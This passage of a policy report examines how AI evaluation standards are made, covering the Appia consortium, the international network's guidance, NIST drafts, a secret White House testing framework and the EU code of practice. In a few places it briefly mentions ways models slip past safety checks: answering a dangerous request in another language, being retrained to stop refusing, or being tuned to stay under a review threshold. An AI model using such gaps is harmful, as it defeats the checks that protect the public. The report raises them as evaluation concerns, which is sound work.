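Intellectual property can also give a company power. A company could hold a patent on a testing method, help write the method into a specification, and then charge everyone who has to use it. Under the template agreements of the Joint Development Foundation (2023), each working group's charter sets the terms that prevent or allow this. The Joint Development Foundation says that only organisations that commit to a project's licensing terms can become members, although a working group can invite individual experts who sign a separate agreement.

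It is unclear which licensing terms Appia chose. It promises that anyone may read its specifications for free, but that doesn't settle who holds patents on what the specifications describe. Some specifications will also refer to documents from ISO and other bodies, which readers may have to buy. Free licences would be a concession of the kind Lerner and Tirole describe, so the choice of terms matters for recruiting later groups as well as for cost.

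The Linux Foundation calls Appia "vendor-neutral", which is true in that no single company owns it. But no neutral party reviews what the members decide. The Joint Development Foundation monitors its projects for things like compliance with its non-profit status, but doesn't get involved in them directly. Only a project's own steering committee can change the intellectual-property terms.

### Advising and deciding

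Appia said at its launch that it would form an advisory board to bring in academia, government and civil society. As of early December 2026, it doesn't seem to have named any members.

An adviser can persuade but can't block anything. Suppose a disability charity on the advisory board wants the criteria for recruitment software to include a test for discrimination against disabled applicants. The members can still leave the test out.

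A vote would help the charity only if the founders were closely divided. If the 13 founders and three outsiders had one vote each, the outsiders could overturn a 7–6 decision among the founders and tie an 8–5 one, but they would lose if the founders were any more united. To protect a small group, the rules would also have to require some support from every group, as the AI Evaluation Consensus study did with its 50% threshold.

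Some outsiders may prefer to advise rather than vote. A regulator that had voted for a specification would find it awkward to reject evidence based on it. A charity that voted and lost would still have lent its name to the result, whereas an adviser can more easily criticise it in public. Appia hasn't said whether it will have to publish the board's advice and explain in writing why it rejected any of it, which is the important question for these groups.

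Other Linux Foundation projects also have members with no formal power. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which OpenAI also helped to found, has a free level for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies, but these members get no vote and no board seat. AAIF's top level costs at least $350,000 a year and is limited to eight members.

### Passing evidence down the supply chain

Most AI products combine work by several companies, and assessing the whole product from scratch for every customer would be slow and expensive. Appia wants each company to assess only the part it controls and pass the evidence on. Nemko Digital gives the example of a company that configures an AI tool for recruitment. With some invented details, the process might go like this:

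1. A developer shows that its language model meets Appia's criteria for security and for documenting known weaknesses.
2. A software firm turns the model into a tool that ranks job applicants. It reuses the developer's evidence and assesses only what it has added, for example by testing whether the ranking puts older applicants at a disadvantage.
3. A bank buys the tool. It relies on both sets of evidence and has to show only that it uses the tool properly, perhaps by having a person review rejections.

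If 200 software firms build on the same model and a thorough assessment of it costs $100,000, sharing one assessment saves them almost $20 million. But a mistake in that assessment would affect all 200 firms, and one of them might have noticed it if each had done its own. The danger resembles that of an informational cascade.

Evidence about AI is also harder to pass on than evidence about a steel bolt. The developer may update the model, leaving the bank with a certificate for a version it no longer uses. The software firm's instructions may change how the model treats applicants, and then the developer's fairness tests are little evidence of how fair the finished tool is. Philip Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, points out that AI systems can change after release and behave differently from one use to another. Dawson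 says insurers need evidence of how a system behaves in actual use to estimate how likely each kind of failure is and how much it would cost. An insurer might therefore accept the developer's evidence on security and still want the whole recruitment tool tested for discrimination.

The savings disappear if customers or regulators at the end of the chain reject the evidence. Suppose the software firm has five customers. Four accept the developer's certificate, and the fifth insists on a fresh $100,000 test of the model. To keep that customer, the firm has to pay as much as if all five had asked for the same test. The firm may not be able to arrange the test, because the developer controls access to the model. A regulator can cause the same problem by refusing the certificate in one important market.

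Appia can't make regulators accept anything, and even official standards take time to gain legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a company following a "harmonised" European standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers, but only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. According to Modulos' *AI Act Standards* (2026), a page for a September webinar, only one such standard had been approved, and the EU hadn't yet cited it.

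No official standards body has approved Appia's specifications, but there is a possible route to approval. LF Decentralized Trust notes that the Joint Development Foundation renewed its status in 2021 as a body that can submit publicly available specifications to ISO and IEC, which may then adopt them as international standards. National standards bodies would vote at that stage, which would give people outside Appia a real say, but mostly over a finished text.

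A regulator will also want to know who checked the model. A developer could declare that its own model conforms, or it could pay an outside laboratory to certify it. Appia's steering committee has yet to decide whether to create certification schemes. Even with outside certification, the developer might choose the laboratory, a practice the Federation of American Scientists objects to.

### How it differs from the Frontier Model Forum

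Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already worked together on outside testing through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Anthropic in 2023. The Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments describes practices among its member companies, which use outside assessors "where appropriate" and decide for themselves when that is. This kind of report can show evaluators what companies already do, but it gives outsiders no basis for saying that a company has fallen short.

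Appia's specifications are supposed to make that possible. Appia also has a broader membership than the Forum, which consists of AI developers, because it includes their customers and an insurer. But Anthropic is not among Appia's founders, and neither are Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later. A bank whose recruitment tool runs on one of these companies' models may have no evidence from the model's developer to reuse.

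The Forum's work could inform Appia's. OpenAI said at the launch that Appia could help turn emerging practices for the most advanced models into open specifications. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions some candidates. It says assessments should disclose which system the evaluators tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities and how they checked the results. These requirements are sensible, and a specification based on practices that companies have tried is more likely to work. But it risks requiring little more of leading developers than they already do.

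### Was it sensible to begin with companies?

The best argument for having companies start the body is that Appia's plan can't work without them. Only the developer has full access to its model and the records of how it was built, so nobody further down the supply chain can produce the evidence that Appia wants to pass on. Companies can also afford to lend staff to working groups for months. And several founders are large buyers. If Siemens or Mastercard wrote a specification into its purchasing contracts, suppliers would have to follow it whether or not they had endorsed it.

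So far, no founder seems to have promised to have its own systems assessed. The launch statements only praise the project and describe what it could achieve. A meaningful promise would have been hard to make, since there was no standard yet to follow. The 13 companies endorsed a process, so their support is not evidence of the quality of the eventual text.

Money and staff haven't obviously made the work faster either. According to the schedule Nemko Digital gave on launch day, Appia would release detailed specifications in August, but none seems to be public as of early December. A few months' delay is normal for a standard, but the evaluators behind AEF-1 had a usable document on the day they introduced themselves.

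Dawson offers a more encouraging precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. It began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, and its safety mark became a signal buyers could rely on. The insurers had a financial reason to want strict tests, because they lost money when products caused fires. But only one of Appia's founders is an insurer, and most of the others make or sell the systems that assessors would examine.

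The main objection is that academics, governments and civil society will get involved after the companies have set the agenda. Appia more or less concedes this on its website, where it tells prospective members that joining early lets them "influence the criteria while they are still taking form".

Part of the agenda is already fixed, because Appia's specifications are meant to help companies show that they meet obligations they already have under a law, a contract or an industry code. If no such obligation covers a harm, a company has nothing to demonstrate. An advisory board could improve the test for age discrimination in the recruitment tool, because many countries prohibit it. The board would have more trouble adding a test for whether the tool rejects people for gaps in their employment history, which is often legal. Appia can reasonably reply that legislators should decide what to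 require and that its job is to make the requirements checkable. But then a certificate of conformity shows only that a system meets existing rules, and a customer could easily take it to mean that the system is fair.

None of this explains why the other groups couldn't have had seats from the start. The plan needs model developers and large buyers, but it would have worked just as well if the first working groups had also included a few universities and charities, which might have spotted gaps that the companies had no reason to look for. The delay gives Appia a chance to correct this cheaply. If it appoints the advisory board before it settles the first specification, and publishes its replies to the board's objections, the board could still affect what the criteria cover. Every change to the criteria will cost money once companies have paid for assessments and passed the results to hundreds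 of customers.

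## Government institutes and their draft evaluation practices

Appia's plan depends on regulators accepting evidence that companies gather, but governments have also been writing their own evaluation guidance. The guidance with the widest official backing is *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

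The guidance is voluntary, but official backing may give evaluators reasons to adopt it that a company's signature can't. They might hope to win government work, or think a future law could borrow from it.

### From San Diego to Seoul

The Network's guidance grew out of talks in San Diego in December 2025, the same month and city in which evaluators launched AEF-1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, hosted the talks. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), companies and other technical organisations attended alongside the institutes. In February the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out.

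Few people would object to the eight points. Evaluators should know what they are testing for, explain their methods, check their results for errors and state how uncertain they are. The July document is about 20 pages long and much more demanding. One of its most specific passages is about elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. If evaluators tune these on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The Network therefore suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

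Following this advice makes the final score less precise. An evaluator with a 200-question benchmark might keep 50 questions for the final score. If the model answers half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 if all 200 had counted. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of questions usually matters more than the share. That is sensible, but it lets evaluators depart a long way from the percentages and still say they follow the guidance.

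The Network also took a position on two practices that the AI Evaluation Consensus panel disagreed on. It tells evaluators to begin with small trial runs, which is close to the piloting that the panel could not agree on. It calls preregistration best practice in its glossary but never asks for it in the main text. The glossary's version is less strict than the panel's, because evaluators must document and approve their plan before testing but don't have to publish it.

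The July document settled none of February's five open questions. Individual institutes discussed three of them in blog posts, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises.

| Open question in February | The Network's guidance in July | Posts by single institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Should evaluators use risk models, which explain how a measured ability could lead to harm? | No answer, though threat models can help to show that a benchmark is relevant | None |
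| What should evaluators prioritise when resources are short? | Still open | France: start from the decision that the results will inform, and begin with light tests |
| What information should evaluators share? | Keep detailed records; no general rule on publishing them | Canada: as much as possible, except dangerous details |
| How flexible should report templates be? | No mention of templates | None |
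| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, not just models? | Outside the document's scope | Singapore: build realistic test environments and combine several kinds of grading |

An evaluator who follows the Canadian advice can cite the support of only one institute, not ten. Publishing separate posts was probably much faster than negotiating a common answer, and it lets the Network see how people react before it takes a position. But a reader could easily mistake one institute's post on the Network's theme for the Network's position.

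It is odd that report templates disappeared, because in February the members had agreed that templates were effective for making evaluations transparent. They disagreed only about how flexible a template should be. Strict templates make reports easy to compare but may include questions that make no sense for an unusual test, while loose ones fit every test but let evaluators omit information that embarrasses them or their client. One compromise would be to separate required fields from optional ones.

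Three of the eight agreed points are also missing from the July guidance: describing each evaluation separately, making the main findings clear to non-specialists, and considering different languages and cultures. The first two, like templates, are about reporting, and the July document has no section on how to write a report. The third omission is harder to explain, because the members had agreed in February that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Swahili, and an evaluator could follow all of the July guidance without checking for such differences.

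Someone outside government might have noticed these gaps if the Network had published a draft, but it doesn't seem to have done so. UK AISI mentions civil society organisations among the participants at the July meeting in Seoul, when the document was already complete, but not at the San Diego talks. These organisations may have more influence on the next document, which will probably be about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers.

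### The American draft behind the guidance

Much of the Network's guidance builds on a NIST draft called AI 800-2, which covers benchmarks that software runs and grades. The draft has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document follows roughly the same order but stops after the second part, which may be why it has so little on reporting.

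CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network published its list. CAISI said the San Diego consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including this draft, and NIST added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. CAISI's draft therefore gained support from nine other members before NIST had finished it, perhaps because CAISI had done the most work on the subject. But the ten members did not reach the same conclusions independently, which matters when counting how many governments agree. If NIST changes its advice in the final version, the Network will have to revise its document or leave evaluators with links to an outdated draft.

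NIST gave the public 60 days to comment on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It asked which practices were useful, missing or wrong, and accepted anything from a marked-up draft to a list of bullet points. Princeton University academics sent research on the reliability of AI agents in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Eighteen civil society groups sent a joint letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, explained that the coalition wanted NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement and to encourage benchmarks for particular fields such as housing and lending.

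No final version of AI 800-2 seems to be public, so it is too early to say whether NIST accepted either request. The Network's document came out more than three months after the letter and includes neither. It mentions hiring software only to explain that a business may care more about finding every strong candidate or about screening out weak ones, and it doesn't tell evaluators to check whether the software treats groups of applicants differently. The coalition wrote to NIST and not to the Network, so the omission isn't a rejection, but it shows how a request can get lost when one body comments on a draft and another builds on it.

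Even after NIST finishes, outsiders will find it hard to tell how the comments were used. CAISI doesn't plan to publish them, although it warns that they may be subject to disclosure. Outsiders can compare the draft with the final text, but they can trace a change to a request only if the senders have published their comments, as the coalition and the Princeton researchers did. A company could ask for a weaker clause and get it without anyone else finding out. Publishing the comments with short replies would solve most of this, and commenters could still send confidential details separately.

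NIST also released four technical drafts for comment in ten months, more than a small charity could easily answer. Two were AI 800-2 and a draft on AI documentation. Another, released in August, was a framework for building customised evaluations, with comments due by 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February.

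### Zero drafts

NIST will publish AI 800-2 as guidance under its own name. In a separate project, announced in March 2025, it writes "zero drafts" that standards bodies can use as starting points. For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, uses the comments to write a full draft, revises that draft after more comments, and then offers it to a standards body. NIST hopes this will make standards development faster and more inclusive, but admits that the two aims are hard to achieve together.

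Taking part in the project is fairly easy. Organisations can gather people for a listening session instead of writing a formal response. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists these sessions, email and two existing working groups among NIST's main sources of input. Submissions become part of the public record, unlike those on AI 800-2.

It is less clear that the project saves time. The first full draft, on public documentation for models and datasets, appeared in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) set a comment deadline of 16 September, and the standards body's process has not started. A well-prepared draft could still shorten that process.

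The other zero draft is about testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST abbreviates to TEVV. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes to clarify these terms because people in AI use them inconsistently. Evaluation is the general term for judging a system against defined criteria, and testing is one strictly specified way of doing so. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. A recruitment tool could pass verification because it ranks applicants exactly as the developer promised, but fail validation because the bank that bought it needs something else.

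NIST intends the standard to be a framework for choosing methods rather than a set of instructions, because the methods are changing too quickly for fixed instructions. That should make it easier to support, since the AI Evaluation Consensus study found that people agree more readily on headings than on details. But a company could follow such a framework and still use weak tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, asked NIST to add a separate appendix with more detail on advanced general-purpose AI. It made the request on 12 September 2025, the last day for comments on the outline. It compared these systems with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. That software accepts one kind of image and gives a narrow range of answers, so it is fairly clear what to test. A general-purpose model might do many more things, including helping someone build a weapon, and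 nobody can list them all in advance.

The argument is good, but the Forum also recommended that NIST base the appendix on emerging practices, such as those in the Forum's own technical reports on member companies. If NIST agreed, the leading developers would strongly influence the part of the standard that applies mainly to them. Other groups could object in their own comments, but they would need to know enough about the companies' methods to propose better ones.

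On 30 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, NIST still listed only the outline for this topic, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether NIST made the change. The project page says that the draft "will not focus on specific TEVV methods", which leaves limited room for what the Forum wants, although an appendix might be an acceptable exception.

The Forum had more success with a smaller request, for guidance on marginal risk, which is the danger an AI system adds to what people can already do with other tools. NIST's November draft covers the closely related topic of uplift, which studies measure by comparing what people can do with and without an AI system. That draft is separate from the TEVV standard, and many others had called for work on uplift, so this evidence doesn't show that the Forum's request led to it.

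### From comments to votes

Even if NIST adds the appendix, the Forum will have to defend it again. NIST plans to submit the TEVV draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. INCITS/AI would then have to propose the project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. From that point, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor to a country's delegation.

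Commenters on a NIST draft have no votes. If 18 charities ask for a clause and one company opposes it, NIST decides whose reasons are better. In ISO and IEC, each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. Companies, universities and charities can't vote directly, so they have to join or lobby a national committee. Some international organisations have liaison status, which lets them comment on drafts and join discussions but not vote.

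A text that reaches the stage of a "draft international standard" goes to all the national bodies. The ISO/IEC Directives have long set two conditions for approval:

- At least two-thirds of the votes from participating members, the countries that have committed themselves to the subcommittee's work, must be in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all the votes, including those of other countries, may be against.

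Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against that come without technical reasons.

Suppose that 30 participating members respond to the TEVV draft, with 21 in favour, seven against and two abstaining. The draft has the support of 21 out of 28, or 75%, so it meets the first condition. Four other countries also vote, two in favour and two against. That brings the votes against to nine out of 32, or 28%, and the draft fails. If two of the nine opponents gave no technical reasons, their votes are not counted. That leaves seven against out of 30, or 23%, and the draft passes.

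The rule makes it hard to approve a standard over the objections of a sizeable minority, and it requires opponents to explain themselves, so they can't block a draft just because they dislike where it came from. In this example, though, a handful of countries decide the outcome, and each country's vote may reflect a discussion among a few experts at home. If most of the experts who can afford to attend work for AI companies, the companies could have a great deal of influence without casting a vote. The 18 civil society groups would need to persuade national committees in many countries to have the same influence.

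A vote in favour means that a national standards body endorses the standard as an organisation. It shows that people read the text and decided not to use their formal right to reject it, which a lack of hostile comments on a NIST draft doesn't show. The vote doesn't commit the country's government to require the standard or its companies to use it.

### The American framework that outsiders can't read

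While NIST was asking the public for comments, the White House was preparing a testing framework in private. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, and officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft. A wider group of companies went through the finished framework with officials on 4 August.

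Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed at that meeting, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a framework that covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either condition. Models that anyone can download are exempt. The government may have access for up to 30 days before release, during which it must store the model securely, limit which employees can use it and log who does. "Trusted partners" outside government also get early access, but the public doesn't know who they are.

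The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and the order didn't require it to, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release in a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. Companies that know the rules can plan their launches around them, which gives them an advantage over competitors that have to guess.

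Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, had already asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to hand over the key documents, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). There is no sign that the government has released the framework since.

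Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact threshold for review could adjust a model to stay just below it, and a published test of hacking ability would soon be useless. The executive order deals with this by classifying the threshold and the process for assessing cyber capabilities. It doesn't classify the framework, and in August a White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying the government needn't "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. By October the government was relying partly on an exemption for national security secrets. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether that is justified.

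The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The agreement is useful to the government because officials can hold the companies to terms both sides have read, but it is much less useful to everyone else. If a company released a model after ten days of review instead of 30, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken a promise or used an exception.

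Outsiders also can't learn much about the framework's quality from the agreement. They lack a full list of who agreed and can't read what was agreed to, so they know less than people in an informational cascade, who can at least see what their predecessors chose. The companies may think the rules are strict and sensible, or they may have signed up because the rules require almost nothing.

They may also have felt unable to refuse. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and that the executive branch is now choosing which products companies can release. Allen wrote for Protect Democracy, which is suing the government and has reason to put the point strongly, and the framework is officially voluntary. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill might accept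 terms it dislikes, and only the framework's text would show how demanding those terms are.

Civil society groups and smaller developers can't meaningfully endorse the framework. They can support the idea of testing models before release, as Protect Democracy does, while asking to see how the government plans to do it. The White House could allow more informed support by publishing the rules on access, security and the choice of trusted partners, and blacking out anything that would help someone evade the tests. The October letter rules this out on the ground that the government can't reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

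## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

In the European Union, the reward for endorsing an evaluation standard is public and legal, whereas outsiders can only guess what companies gain or risk by accepting the White House framework. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", for example by helping someone carry out a large-scale attack, have extra duties under Article 55 of the Act. They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

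The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice that independent experts wrote and companies may choose to sign. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which contains the evaluation standard. The drafters assumed that the safety and security chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

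### What a signature changes

The code creates no legal duties of its own, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but it has to find its own way to convince the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act, that it complies. Signatories can show that they follow the code, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promised them less administrative work and more legal certainty in return.

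CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, probably overstates this benefit by calling it a "presumption of conformity", which is the protection a harmonised European standard gives. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories acknowledge that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The draft also describes the code as a possible stopgap until a harmonised standard exists.

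The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office had to wait a year before enforcing them for new models and two years for existing ones, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) explains that the AI Office can demand information, require companies to reduce risks, take a model off the market and impose fines. Signing the code is more binding than promising to follow a standard but less binding than a legal requirement, because ignoring the code does not itself break the law, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest defence if the AI Office investigates.

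### What companies have to do

Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and humans losing control of a model. They must also look for other systemic risks themselves. Their evaluations must give accurate results in the test, give some indication of how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible. Evaluators must try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as the people likely to misuse the model would. A test that counts refusals as evidence of safety isn't enough if criminals could cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing.

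The code is unusually specific about what evaluation teams need, which includes relevant expertise, computing power, engineering support, suitable access to the model and time. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The company then sends the AI Office a report on the model with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder for the company to show only flattering examples.

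Companies must use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff, unless they search early and still can't appoint anyone qualified, or their model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Any model that went on sale before the code was published can be a reference model without going through the code's full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A company's next flagship will usually fail that test, because companies release flagships to beat the old scores, but a smaller and cheaper model might pass.

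After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safety measures. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

### How the experts wrote it

The AI Office chose 13 experts to chair the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, who has cited the UN's climate panel as a model for AI policy. The chairs were not supposed to have financial interests in the outcome. The people who drafted this code would not have to follow it, whereas evaluators wrote AEF-1 and companies are writing Appia's specifications.

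The chairs ran four working groups, and the AI Office held a separate workshop for model providers on 23 October 2024, as Lacourt (2024) reports in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders could discuss the first draft in a plenary, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

| Date | Step | Reported participation |
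|---|---|---|
| To September 2024 | Public consultation | 427 submissions |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 survey responses |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 survey responses |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | No total found; comments closed on 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | More than 1,000 stakeholders over the whole process |
| 1 August 2025 | First list of signatories | 26 companies |

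The announcements mention model providers, small businesses, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil society, but they don't seem to give a number for any of these groups. The 354 responses to the first draft could have come mostly from companies or mostly from charities. Respondents also had to work fast, because the form asked about the draft measure by measure and was due exactly two weeks after publication (ACT | The App Association, *ACT Survey Response GPAI code of practice*, 2024).

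Officials followed the drafting from outside the working groups. The European Commission planned a briefing for the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament invited the chairs to a meeting, both in December 2024. After publication, the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The companies' endorsements depended on this official endorsement, because signing the code would have brought no legal benefit if officials had rejected it.

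### One requirement in three versions

The rule on outside testing before release shows what comments could change. The AI Act doesn't explicitly require such testing, and The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the first draft went further than the Act. The table compares three versions.

| Question | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
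| When does a company need outside testing? | Before release, to a "sufficient" extent | If it can't show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to test it | Unless the model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer |
| What if it can't find an evaluator? | Left open | Use its own tests and explain why | Use its own tests, explain why, and allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk |
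| How long do evaluators get? | Enough time | Enough time | At least 20 business days in most cases |
| Can evaluators report independently? | Not settled for tests before release | Yes, with protection from retaliation | No express guarantee for tests before release |

The European Commission published the first draft of the code with questions for readers, such as when outside testing would be "counterproductive or unnecessary" and how to allow for an immature evaluation industry. Companies objected that there were too few evaluators, that testing could be needlessly burdensome, and that a testing requirement might in effect force them to get approval before releasing a model. Other stakeholders wanted mandatory testing, and some asked for stricter rules than those in the draft.

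The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* responded to both sides of the debate over outside testing by keeping it but limiting it to certain cases. It also noted that companies would submit the results only when they released the model, and could disagree with the evaluators as long as they said so in their report. This made it hard to argue that evaluators would have a veto. The draft didn't name the people behind each objection, but it did say which objections came from companies and how the drafters had responded. NIST, by contrast, doesn't plan to publish the comments on its benchmark guidance.

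The final text limits comparisons with rival models more strictly than the second draft did. Suppose a company's new model can help people plan cyberattacks, but a rival's model already on sale in Europe is just as dangerous. The company could have argued under the second draft that its model added no risk. The final text allows the comparison only if the company has detailed information about the rival's model and no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. Most companies don't have such information about a competitor's closed model.

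The final text gives evaluators weaker publication rights than the second draft did. The second draft promised them the "ability to independently report results" of pre-release tests. The final text clearly protects publication only for evaluators who get access after release. For earlier tests, it says that companies must pass on available reports in a way that lets evaluators keep control over publishing them, but a confidentiality agreement could still leave an evaluator with little to publish. The drafters explained their changes to the second draft, but no similar explanation seems to exist for the final text, so it isn't possible to say whose comments led to the weaker protection.

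### Scientific rigour and missing numbers

In the first draft, the chairs asked how to define scientific rigour. Paskov and colleagues, most of them at RAND, proposed that evaluations should have internal validity (the result is true in the test setting), external validity (the result is informative about the world outside), reproducibility and portability (other organisations can easily run the test on their own systems). The second draft adopted all four, and its definition of internal validity matches the one in their paper almost word for word. A few researchers with a precise proposal seem to have had more influence on this part than hundreds of survey responses, although some of those responses may have made the same suggestion.

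The second draft set a target of making 25% of larger companies' evaluations fully portable, but the final text drops portability and requires only the other three qualities. This hurts outside evaluators most, because they would have to rebuild a company's test before they could check it.

The third draft also dropped all the other numerical targets in the second draft and tightened the reporting rules instead. Under those targets, 80% of the evaluations a company relied on for the highest level of risk had to be state of the art. For those evaluations, the engineering time spent bringing out the model's abilities was supposed to reach 75% of the time spent on the company's largest internal project outside safety.

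There were good reasons to drop the percentage targets. A company with three excellent evaluations and two mediocre ones would have scored 60% on the first target, and could have reached 100% by cancelling the other two, even if they might have found something. But anyone can see whether a company has missed a target of 80%, while people can argue about what counts as "state of the art". Companies also got a shorter document. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes a draft with 16 safety commitments. The final chapter has ten, partly because the drafters merged some of them.

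Paskov and colleagues also proposed a taskforce of vetted independent researchers to keep evaluation standards up to date, because a rigid standard can do harm in a fast-changing field. It could have sat within the scientific panel or the advisory forum that the AI Act created, but the EU doesn't seem to have taken up the proposal. The code does have a taskforce, but its founders are the signatories, the AI Office chairs it, and its job is to make sure that companies apply the code consistently.

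When the chairs of the safety chapter handed over the final text, they asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency changes in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The legal certainty that comes from signing is worth less to a company if the regulator lacks the staff to investigate companies that don't sign.

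### Who had the drafters' attention

Model providers had workshops with the chairs in addition to the surveys and working groups open to everyone else. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave large AI companies privileged access. Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, had already criticised "procedural hurdles" to involving a wider range of people. The chairs listed the workshops in the third draft and said they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible.

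Some separate meetings were probably unavoidable, because only the companies know whether they can safely give an outsider access to an unreleased model. They are unlikely to explain their security to a plenary of 1,000 people. But the chairs could have published a summary of each workshop, with confidential details removed, and offered civil society groups as many meetings.

It is hard to tell how much the extra access mattered. The final text kept outside testing despite the companies' objections, which suggests that they didn't get everything they wanted. But the first two drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the final text doesn't. Non-discrimination is now one of many examples that companies consider when they look for further risks. A company that decides discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model doesn't need to hire anyone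 to test for it.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risks, rather than the workshops, could explain this result. The Act defines these risks as specific to the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate on a large scale. The outcome was similar for the international network's guidance, where a civil rights coalition's request also failed.

Companies also had bargaining power that didn't depend on meetings, because only providers of general-purpose models can sign the code, so only they could threaten not to. Opposition from charities to the final text would not have changed the list of signatories.

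### Who signed and who refused

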